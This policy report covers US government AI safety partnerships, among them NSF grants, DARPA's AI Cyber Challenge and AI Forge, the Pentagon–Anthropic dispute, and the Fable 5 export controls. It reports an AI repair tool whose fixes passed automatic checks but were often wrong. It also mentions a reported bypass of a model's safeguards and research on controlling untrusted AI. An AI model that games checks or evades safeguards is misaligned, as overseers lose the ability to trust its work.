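NSF opened Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT) in January 2024 with five philanthropic partners: the Ford Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Pivotal Ventures, the Siegel Family Endowment and the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. The programme covered AI, biotechnology and disaster prevention. In its call for proposals, *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* (2024), NSF asked for teams from several disciplines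 and sectors that would build ethical, legal and social considerations into a technology from the start.

In September 2024 NSF announced more than $18 million for 44 teams:

| Type of award | Number | Maximum for each |
|---|---|---|
| Planning grant | 21 | $300,000 over two years |
| Workshop | 9 | $75,000 |
| Full project | 14 | $1.5 million over three years |

NSF counted each institution in a joint project as a separate team, so the 14 full awards went to eight projects. One project, shared by four institutions, is about letting people help protect the privacy of data used to train AI. The planning grants include one for Vanderbilt University to work on a generative AI system for training emergency dispatchers and one for the University of California, Santa Cruz, to work on speech recognition with people who stutter.

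These subjects are socio-technical, and some bear directly on safety. But ReDDDoT was not mainly an AI safety programme. It also funded work on human waste, phosphorus pollution and flood risk.

NSF published a second call on 18 April 2025, offering $12 million for about 31 grants. The first call mentioned empowering "economically disadvantaged and marginalized populations", but the second referred to "all Americans", according to the copy in HigherGov's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies*. NSF has since archived the first call, and it is unclear whether the agency made any awards under the second.

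### The grants NSF ended

On the day it published that call, NSF also announced new priorities and ended many grants that did not fit them. NSF considers subjects such as misinformation, environmental justice, and diversity, equity and inclusion to be outside these priorities, according to the American Institute of Physics. By late May NSF had reported more than 1,700 terminations. Nearly 300 were in its social, behavioural and economic sciences directorate, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025).

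Some of the cancelled grants concerned how people deal with AI. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for research on AI literacy more than a year before it was due to end. She received no official explanation, according to Miller and Zimmer (2025) in the New York Times. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) reported that the cancelled work also covered deepfakes.

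Cancelling a grant late in a project saves relatively little money. An $881,188 study at MIT of why people accept or reject misinformation had only ten weeks left when NSF terminated its grant, according to The Tech's *The NSF terminates multiple MIT-affiliated grants* (2025). Indicator, a publication about online deception, confirmed that NSF had terminated at least 25 grants for misinformation research worth $24.5 million, of which the agency could recover about $7.5 million. The government had already spent more than two-thirds of the money, and some teams may have had to stop before they could analyse their data.

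The administration gave a reason for each of its two main targets, DEI and misinformation. NSF said its efforts to widen participation should not favour some groups over others or exclude anyone, according to IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*. The concern about misinformation was censorship. Trump had signed an order in January 2025 on "restoring freedom of speech", and his supporters argued that researchers who label claims as false help others to suppress them.

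*After Trump's Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing* (2025), an article in the conservative magazine The Federalist, cites Course Correct as an example. NSF awarded the University of Wisconsin-Madison $5 million for this dashboard, which was meant to help journalists identify misinformation about vaccines and elections. A university spokesman said the project, by then called Chime In, created and tested high-quality information on public health.

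Researchers rejected the charge of censorship. Marshall Van Alstyne, a Boston University economist, lost a grant to study how to encourage social media users to verify the sources of their posts. "That's really not the nature of our research," he said in The New York Times' *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025). The newspaper found no call to censor content in the grant abstracts it reviewed.

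The administration's concern about a dashboard that flags claims is reasonable, because an abstract does not show how others may later use a tool. But that concern is a poor reason to end research on AI literacy or on why people believe false claims, since neither need restrict anybody's speech. Both subjects have also become more important for safety as AI has made convincing falsehoods easy to produce.

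The way NSF chose which awards to end made the decisions harder to defend. Its staff union complained that the agency had ended awards without the knowledge of the officers who managed them. Portland State University lost a grant of almost $1 million for a project called Diverse Internships in Semiconductor Careers. Goforth, who worked on it, told AIP that the project's name had probably attracted attention. If officials were searching for particular words, researchers had a strong incentive to avoid those words, even if their research stayed the same.

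The first court rulings were mixed. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered NSF and other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers while their case continued. In August a judge in New York refused a request by 16 states to block NSF's new priorities. By September, Grant Witness, a volunteer database of cancelled awards, had provided evidence in five lawsuits (Duncombe, 2025, *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations*).

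### What survived as measurement, validity and adoption

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House extended the same policy to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that organisations use to find and control the risks of their AI systems. It told NIST to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The stated aim, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), was to protect free speech and ensure that AI bought by the government reflects truth rather than "social engineering agendas". Eight months later NIST still listed the revised framework as future work.

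The effect will depend on how broadly NIST interprets DEI. The existing framework treats controlling harmful bias as part of making AI trustworthy, and the plan does not list bias among the subjects to remove. If NIST removes the guidance on bias anyway, a bank that follows the framework may no longer think to check whether its loan model makes more mistakes about one group of applicants. That check matters whatever one thinks of DEI programmes, because it can show that the model does not work.

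Research on people and AI has continued at both agencies, often described in new terms. When NIST and NSF founded TRAILS, NIST announced that the institute would support communities "whose voices have been marginalized". By July 2025, TRAILS was describing its aims in terms of "tech innovation and competitiveness", though it still included human rights among them.

ARIA continued as a measurement programme. On 18 September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run evaluations like ARIA's. In August it had asked for comments on TEVV-Athlon, a draft four-stage method for designing tests around a system's real uses and risks, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2026).

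"Validity" is a good replacement for much of the old vocabulary. A medical chatbot that patients misunderstand fails at its purpose, so a researcher can study the misunderstanding as a failure of validity. The term works less well for harm to people who never use the system, such as the subject of a faked video, because the software may have done exactly what its user wanted.

Making adoption the goal changes the research question. The AI Action Plan treats distrust as one reason why hospitals and other large organisations are slow to use AI, and NIST planned roundtables on such barriers in healthcare, finance and education. These roundtables could uncover real safety problems, because nurses may distrust a tool for good reason. But if a hospital measures only how often staff follow the model's advice, it will count an exhausted nurse who has stopped checking that advice as a success.

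### Whether civil society could afford to take part

Civil society groups contributed most visibly to ARIA's red-teaming. In October 2024, Humane Intelligence and an unnamed government partner invited some of the best performers from the pilot to a conference to attack office software from four organisations. The exercise tested the products and whether red-teamers could use NIST's list of generative AI risks. Civil society groups may be better able than a measurement laboratory such as NIST to recruit hundreds of outside participants in a few weeks.

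ReDDDoT did more to help such groups financially than NIST's consortium, whose members work unpaid. Nonprofits could apply to ReDDDoT directly, and NSF banned voluntary cost sharing, so a rich university could not improve its chances by offering its own money.

Even so, only six of the 44 ReDDDoT awards went to organisations other than universities. Three of those six went to groups that work on technology and society: the research institute Data & Society, the Mozilla Foundation and Development Gateway. Universities may have paid community groups as partners in other projects, but the universities would have held the grant and written the budget.

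Data & Society received an NSF planning grant to study AI's environmental effects with public participation. Such grants pay at most $150,000 a year, roughly enough for one researcher and some meetings, and NSF meant them to prepare teams for larger proposals. If NSF does not offer the larger grants, a nonprofit will have spent two years preparing a proposal it cannot submit, and it cannot move its staff to other projects as easily as a university can.

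### What would count as faster progress

Biden called for faster socio-technical progress but did not say how to measure it. Papers are the easiest output to count, and they show that researchers finished something, but a paper on nurse fatigue helps nobody if no hospital changes its shifts. The number of papers would also depend heavily on how many grants NSF made, so it would mostly measure spending.

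Harms avoided would be the best measure, but they are the hardest to measure. If a new screen design cut the share of emergency patients who wait too long from 5% to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 patients per design for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. ARIA's pilot had 19 field testers and no comparison of this kind. Neither its scores nor the list of ReDDDoT awards can support a claim that the work prevented harm.

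Whether others adopt the methods is a more realistic measure. In late 2024 Humane Intelligence ran a similar public exercise with Singapore's government, covering nine countries and languages, and Kennedy and colleagues report that it produced data for new tests. The exercise shows that public red-teaming can work outside the United States, but it took place within months of NIST's pilot, so it does not show that the pilot led anyone to adopt the method.

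Adoption can also be a misleading measure, since an organisation may use a method and ignore the result. Marks (2026) warns managers in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that they can complete a process without understanding an evaluation. NIST would need to ask whether a test had led a developer to change a product or a hospital to reject one.

The time from a finding to its use in practice is the closest measure of "accelerating", and some of the dates are available for ARIA. NIST ran the pilot in September and October 2024, published its report in November 2025 and released the manual in September 2026. Turning the pilot into instructions that others could follow therefore took almost two years, and the full interval won't end until an organisation uses them to fix something.

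NIST has not published a comparable figure for earlier projects, so it is unclear whether two years is fast for this kind of work. It is slow compared with AI development, since companies replaced the models in the pilot long before the manual appeared. The method may last longer than the models. Greenberg and colleagues expect others to need time and money to adopt it, particularly for studies with people. NIST could use ARIA's dates as a baseline for its next evaluation and record what each user of the manual changed because of it.

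## Defense Department programmes: contracts, prizes and other transactions

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, can pay companies for joint research on terms largely negotiated between them. NIST's consortium agreement does not allow that, and NSF mostly pays universities. DARPA, the department's research agency, has also used large cash prizes to get rival teams working on the same problem. The department also buys from AI companies, and in 2026 a dispute over purchase terms led it to blacklist a leading developer.

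### Agreements outside the purchasing rules

The Defense Department can partner with companies on AI safety research through other transactions, which are agreements that most procurement and grant rules don't cover. A company that signs an ordinary defence contract may have to follow federal accounting standards and give the government standard rights in its inventions. A software firm with plenty of private customers may turn down a contract on those terms, but it can negotiate both in an other transaction.

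Congress gave the department two main other-transaction authorities, both in title 10. Section 4021 covers research. Section 4022, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, lets the heads of DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and the military departments, among others, pay for prototypes. A prototype project must be "directly relevant to enhancing the mission effectiveness" of the department's personnel, or must improve equipment that the military uses or plans to acquire. A tool that finds hidden rules in a military planning model would qualify, but a study of how tired nurses use a triage model probably wouldn't, unless they worked in an army hospital.

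Under section 4021, the government should pay no more of a project's cost than the other parties combined, as far as the department considers this practicable. A developer and a university that joined a $4 million interpretability project would normally supply at least $2 million between them, though officials could accept less if they considered that share impracticable.

Section 4022 has easier terms for newcomers. The department can sign a prototype agreement if non-federal sources pay at least a third of the cost, so a traditional arms manufacturer working alone would have to find $3 million for a $9 million prototype. It could avoid this by giving a significant part of the work to a nonprofit research institution or a "nontraditional" contractor (roughly, a firm that has not recently done defence work under the government's full accounting standards). Most AI developers would probably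 qualify as nontraditional. There are also exceptions for small businesses and unusual circumstances.

Section 4021 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code shields developers' proposals and confidential technical information from Freedom of Information Act requests for five years, so developers need not rely on the Act's Exemption 4 alone to protect their secrets.

According to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress told the defense secretary in 2017 to establish a preference for other transactions in science, technology and prototype programmes where the secretary considers it appropriate. Other transactions are faster partly because they drop safeguards. GAO, for example, generally won't hear a losing bidder's protest against an award.

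NASA has had a similar power since 1958, and the Energy Department and some health agencies have their own versions. Homeland Security's power expires unless Congress renews it. A 2022 amendment recorded in the U.S. Code moved the expiry date to 30 September 2024, so a partnership there could continue after the power used to create it had expired.

In a prize competition, the agency describes a result and pays whoever achieves it. The Defense Department has its own authority to award prizes under section 4025, and a 2010 law lets any federal agency hold prize competitions. The agency spends less on failed attempts, but the losers bear most of their own costs, which discourages small teams unless they get help along the way.

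### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a health research agency interested in protecting medical software. Teams had to build systems that could find and repair flaws in other people's software without human help. The challenge shows how quickly a well-funded partnership can move, and DARPA kept unusually good records of it, but it was not AI safety research in the narrow sense because teams did not have to make an AI model safer.

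Anthropic, Google and OpenAI provided technical support, and each gave the seven finalists $50,000 apiece in model credits for the final, a total of $350,000 per company, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Microsoft had donated computing credits for the semifinal.

The prizes totalled $29.5 million. The top three finalists won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, and most of the remaining $21 million went to teams at earlier stages. These earlier awards partly address the funding problem for small teams, since a good semifinal result paid for another year's work.

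In the final, the systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on versions of real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), teams earned points for proving that a flaw existed and more points for a repair that left the program working. They earned fewer points the longer they took, and inaccurate submissions reduced their scores.

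| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws in the final but later corrected this to 63, which raised the percentages. The teams also supplied repairs for 11 of the real flaws, which nobody had planted.

The improvement in one year is striking, but the two rounds used different programs and flaws, and AI models got much better in between. Some of the gain would have happened without DARPA. The prize clearly got 42 teams to work on a common test with a fixed deadline, and it made the results public.

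Running costs were low. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a set of slides from the second-placed company, Trail of Bits, reports total spending of $359,000 in the final round, including $82,000 on language models. DARPA's figure of about $152 per task makes the work look cheaper than it was, because a task could be a proof, a repair or a verdict on someone else's bug report, and several teams often dealt with the same flaw. The teams found 72 different flaws, at an average of about $5,000 each. That is still a good price for a serious flaw, but it excludes the prizes and two years of engineers' time.

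Reliability mattered more than sophisticated techniques. Team Atlanta, led by researchers from Georgia Tech, won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, and built most of its lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom are also at Georgia Tech, calculate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

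Their study also bears on AI safety researchers' worry that a model can satisfy an automatic check without doing what its user wanted. They gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI repair tools, both using a model from early 2025. One, Claude Code, produced repairs that passed every automatic check for 53 of the 63 flaws, but human reviewers found that 20 of those 53 repairs were wrong. One stopped a program from crashing but made it draw the edges of images in the wrong colours. Newer models would probably do better, but a team that relied on the automatic checks alone would not know by how much.

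### Released but hard to use

According to DARPA (2024), teams had to agree to release their systems as open-source software to enter the final or collect prize money. Four of the seven finalists released theirs on the day of the results, and the others followed. This condition is much stronger than NIST's consortium rule on inventions because the winners had to release a working product, not just give up their claims to it.

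More than half a year after the teams released their seven systems, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) went through the code and reported in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were "largely unusable" outside the teams that had built them. Each team had built its system for the competition's own cloud service, which the organisers had since shut down. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines on that service. The teams had also duplicated work, each writing its own software to track its spending on language models.

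Chin and colleagues, who work mostly at Georgia Tech, then wrote a common framework that runs on an ordinary local machine and moved the winning system to it. The system found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them of high severity, in eight open-source projects. The technology therefore worked outside the competition once the team had made it portable. DARPA had set aside $1.4 million, less than 5% of the prize money, for teams to integrate their systems into real software. Future organisers might do better to include portability in the score.

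A similar prize could suit some AI safety problems. The organisers of the Cyber Challenge knew where most of the flaws were because they had planted them, so they could tell who had found them. A contest to find hidden rules deliberately trained into a model would work in much the same way. It would be harder to offer a prize for a good explanation of a model's behaviour, because researchers don't agree on what a good explanation is, and teams would soon learn to write explanations that pleased the judges.

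### AI Forge

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that DARPA lead a programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness with CAISI and NSF. DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies, which it has not named, and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. It launched the programme, called AI Forge, on 1 June 2026. AI Forge is the department's nearest equivalent to the partnerships that NSM-25 called for, although it began under Trump's plan and its stated purpose is national security.

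*AI Forge* (2026), the research agenda DARPA published at the launch, lists 15 problems, five of which concern interpretability. DARPA argues that many current methods find only correlations, while the military needs to know causes. Suppose a planning model rejects routes that send lorries over a certain bridge. A correlational method might show that a signal associated with floods is strong inside the model whenever it rejects such a route. A causal method would turn that signal down and check whether the model then uses the bridge. If the model still rejects the routes, the signal was not the reason, and the correlation would have misled an officer who relied on it.

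Another of the five warns that if this work is automated, the software that explains a model's decisions may write fluent but false explanations, and operators may then trust the model too much. This is the closest AI Forge comes to the socio-technical work at NIST and NSF, because the danger is in how people respond to the explanation.

Control research looks for ways to keep an AI system within the limits its operators set, even if the system cannot be trusted. The robustness problems concern how to keep systems working under deliberate attack, including attacks on their training data.

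DARPA justifies public funding much as the researchers at the 2025 SLES workshop did, by arguing that companies neglect work with no immediate commercial payoff. This argument is plausible for work such as keeping a system secure on a battlefield. It is less convincing for interpretability, because several leading developers have their own interpretability teams. Universities can still contribute to that research, provided they get access to models large enough to be worth studying.

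### Who gets the money

AI Forge pays only universities directly, including military academies. In its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to support several projects a year, each for up to one year and at $750,000 to $3 million or more. The cap per project in the first cycle was $1.5 million, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the forum's website. Projects also receive cloud computing and access to frontier models in addition to this funding. DARPA's launch documents do not give a total budget, but seven projects at the cap would cost about as much as the whole first round of NSF's SLES programme and spend the money several times faster.

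A nonprofit, Riverside Research, runs the forum. It collects five-page proposals, which a governing council reviews, and the best teams present their ideas at a "Pitch Day". The winners sign subcontracts with Riverside Research, so DARPA does not have to negotiate with each university. DARPA also asked universities whether they had ever signed such a subcontract within 30 days and, if not, which terms had delayed them. It apparently expects university paperwork to cause delays too.

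Some of the conditions favour open research. Teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences, and all the work must count as fundamental research, the kind that universities normally publish. Other conditions limit who can take part. Each university may submit only one proposal per cycle. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign researchers can join only with the government's approval. National laboratories may not take part, which excludes the people who test models for nuclear risks. A small safety nonprofit could join only as a university's partner or subcontractor.

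Demand was strong, with nearly 130 responses to the request for information, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* page. In August 2026 the forum's website listed 129 institutions, 13 government sponsors and no active projects. It listed no AI companies, and in October DARPA was still advertising to them, promising that they could "expand national security credibility". Some companies may be helping without being listed, but the programme depends on AI companies for models and computing power, so their absence matters more than a shortage of universities would.

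The first deadline for proposals was 24 August, according to Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities. By November the forum was in its second cycle, with nine problems instead of 15 and a new subject, assurance, which includes how to check scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts (GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*). The site still showed no awards, so either the announcement of the first cycle's winners is late or there were none.

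Sixteen months after the Action Plan, AI Forge had an agenda and many universities waiting to take part, but no published research. SLES took about 21 months from the first talks to the first grants, so DARPA may still be a little faster. Its speed advantage should grow in later rounds, because it plans a new call roughly every six months and won't have to set up the forum again.

### The dispute with Anthropic

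In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's agreement was an other transaction for a prototype. The department and Anthropic then clashed over the company's refusal to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

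In February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. The designation lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It has won one case and lost the other. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found one designation unlawful. She wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The court delayed the effect of its ruling, and Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

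The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that motives did not matter under the law before them. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" the company might change the model to block uses the contract allowed.

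Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic also argued that the government had violated its right to free speech and avoided the normal procedure for cancelling a contract. The majority rejected the free speech claim.

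The department has a good argument about who should decide. Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but not the head of an AI company, and a commander needs to know before a battle whether the software will refuse an order. Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, just as a ladder maker may refuse to certify a ladder as scaffolding. "All lawful purposes" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because existing law may permit kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee.

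Even if both arguments are right, the blacklisting is hard to justify. If the department could not accept Anthropic's terms, it could have let the agreement end and bought from one of the other three developers. (NSPM-11, signed in June, has a clause on terminating contracts.) Forbidding contractors to use Claude goes further, and makes sense only if the danger was hidden changes to the model rather than the restrictions Anthropic had openly requested.

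### The cost to research

The ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government, and the company's testing agreement with the Commerce Department remained in place through the dispute. No research project is publicly known to have ended because of the dispute, which is more likely to do harm by keeping new projects from starting.

University research for the Pentagon is the most exposed to the ban. A team with an AI Forge award would be working for the department under a subcontract, so the ban could well stop it from using Claude. The team could still study other companies' models, but a method for detecting hidden rules is more useful if researchers have tried it on several developers' models, since each company trains its models differently. Excluding Claude would also leave out one of the strongest models.

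Defensive security work may also suffer. Anthropic had helped equip the teams in the AI Cyber Challenge six months before the designation. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, later urged the Pentagon to use the company's Mythos model to look for gaps in the department's cyber security, Defense Daily reported.

Other developers may also have become less frank with the Defense Department, because Anthropic's description of how it restricts Claude became evidence against it in the appeals court. A developer trains a model to refuse help with nerve agents in much the same way as it would train one to refuse a military task, so a company's lawyers might now prefer to tell the department less about either, even though joint safety research depends on such details. Companies could instead discuss their restrictions earlier and in writing to avoid a similar dispute.

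Better interpretability would have made this dispute easier to settle. The department had no dependable way to check whether anyone had altered a new version of Claude, so the judges had to decide whether it was reasonable to fear that Anthropic might do so. The methods that AI Forge is meant to produce might eventually make such a check possible, but the department's researchers would need Anthropic's permission to look inside the model.

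## The June 2026 memorandum and executive order

In the first week of June 2026, Trump signed two documents that changed how agencies work with AI developers. Executive Order 14409 (2 June) offered developers a voluntary way to let the government examine powerful models before release. NSPM-11 (5 June) rescinded NSM-25 and gave a smaller group of agencies a new instruction on partnerships. A week later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two models from Anthropic, whose models it was already testing by agreement, and Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers.

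### The old clause and the new one

NSPM-11 mainly aims to get AI into military and intelligence use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the memorandum's purpose as putting the best systems into the hands of "warfighters and intelligence professionals". Section 4(c) of the memorandum comes closest to replacing the sentence on partnerships in NSM-25.

| | NSM-25, section 3.3(h)(i) | NSPM-11, section 4(c) |
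|---|---|---|
| Agencies | Defense, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, NSF, NSA, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Defense, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence, NSA |
| Duty | "shall pursue partnerships as appropriate" | "shall develop partnerships" |
| Partners | Government, industry, civil society, universities and others | "willing private-sector companies" |
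| Purpose | Faster technical and socio-technical progress in AI safety and trustworthiness | Securing the most advanced American AI |
| Deadline | None | 120 days, which ended on 3 October 2026 |

Trump's instruction is firmer than Biden's. An agency that approached ten companies and signed agreements with none of them would have complied with Biden's instruction, but it would comply with Trump's only if all ten were unwilling.

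Section 4(c) covers a narrower subject, though, and has more in common with NSM-25's clause on AI security than with its separate clause on safety. It mentions "malicious distillation attacks", in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The White House suggests that agencies and companies share intelligence about threats, test models together by attacking them, vet staff and protect data centres.

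It also suggests joint security research that companies "cannot undertake alone", which is a sensible test for when the government should take part. The Energy Department's nuclear classifier would meet that test, because Anthropic could not have written the list of risk indicators by itself. But the classifier protects the public from misuse of a model, whereas section 4(c) is mostly about protecting the model.

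NSPM-11 does not mention civil society partners or socio-technical research, and it mentions academia only once, as a source of technical talent. It is not addressed to Commerce or NSF. Both keep their legal powers, which come from statutes, but the memorandum gives neither a reason to start a new partnership.

The memorandum retains some safety research under other names. Section 5(d) directs agencies to prioritise research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. The memorandum defines steerability as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what AI researchers call alignment. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system, which depends on people as well as software. For example, an analyst who accepts every answer at the end of a twelve-hour shift is not monitoring the system,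 so a researcher could reasonably propose a study of fatigue in analysts. A study of fatigue in nurses would be harder to justify, because the research has to serve "mission requirements".

Those requirements include constitutional protections, but *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's language on civil liberties "lip service".

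### Ending contracts

Section 3(b) requires agency heads, as far as the law allows, to end a company's contracts for national security systems if the company has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or make major changes to it without the government's approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) singled out the clause in its advice to contractors. The clause probably reflects the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted three months earlier.

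Termination "for default or for convenience" is procurement language, so the clause probably does not cover unpaid research agreements. But the memorandum lists "test and evaluation arrangements" among the possible exceptions, which suggests that some testing might need one. An exception lasts at most a year, and the agency head must personally report it to the White House in writing. A government scientist who wanted to study an excluded company's model might therefore need a cabinet secretary's help.

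It is unclear how many partnerships the four agencies had formed when the 120 days ran out. Section 4(c) does not require them to name their partners or report on the work, even to the president. Some arrangements of this kind existed by then. DARPA had launched AI Forge, whose subjects overlap with those in section 5(d), and Anthropic had promised the government joint research on AI security. Section 4(c) had little to do with either, because AI Forge began four days before Trump signed the memorandum and Anthropic's promise resulted from the export control dispute.

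### What the executive order offers developers

The executive order is about cyberattacks. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency until 1 August to design the following procedure:

1. The government measures what models can do in cyberattacks, using classified benchmarks. The NSA's director decides which ones are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
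2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model next.

The order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to the trusted partners, though people often describe it as coming before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves. A developer could hand over a model on 1 March, release it to the partners on 31 March, and still not know when it could sell the model to everyone else.

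Early access for partners can help because a new model might find flaws in the software that a hospital or power company uses, and the operators need to fix them before criminals get the same model. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate how they search for such flaws and distribute repairs.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that a permit scheme would have needed a statute, and that the order did not rely on one.

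The AI center at NIST had tested frontier models for almost two years, but the order does not name it. The order only requires the lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security. The order would not cover a model that deceived its users or gave dangerous medical advice unless the model was also good at hacking.

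The Congressional Research Service also warns that developers may decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short, and that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract hackers. The order provided no funding, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any to run the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

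Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality that quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone.

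The letter gave no details of the danger. The Atlantic Council also cites an anonymous White House official, who told Politico that the government turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal story that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House beforehand.

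The government had a better argument than those its officials made in public. Because Fable and Mythos share a model, only the safeguards kept Mythos's hacking skills from the general public. A narrow bypass might lead to a broader one, and a hostile intelligence service that found the broader one would not disclose it. Officials who learned of a bypass three days after the launch could not have known how far it went.

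Anthropic replied that the bypass was limited. In the worst case in Amazon's report, Fable wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

Anthropic also explained that it deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are almost certainly innocent, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A bypass can therefore be real but harmless if it lets through only requests that were blocked as a precaution. Anthropic believes that all the bypasses of Fable reported by the end of June were of this kind. Its comparison with other models is convincing about the technique Amazon reported, but it can't rule out a worse one that nobody had reported.

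Even if the danger was serious, export controls were a poor way to deal with it because they applied only to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the controls would have cut off a German hospital's security team but let an American criminal keep using Fable.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to Anthropic, researchers at the AI center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". However, Kessler testified that the center is the part of Commerce that assesses such risks. If its staff thought highly of the old safeguards, their findings gave little reason to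 block the model.

On the same day, possibly in return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, teams for joint research, and a "significant compute allocation". The computing power would be very useful to a center with $10 million a year. But an agency can keep a gift only if the donor gets nothing in exchange, and Anthropic had just got its product back. A CRADA would avoid this problem, but Anthropic does not say which kind of agreement it will use.

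### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce regularly sends such letters to companies selling chips or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

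Commerce gave two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require licences for specific exports. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, and that the letter did not explain what Fable had to do with them.

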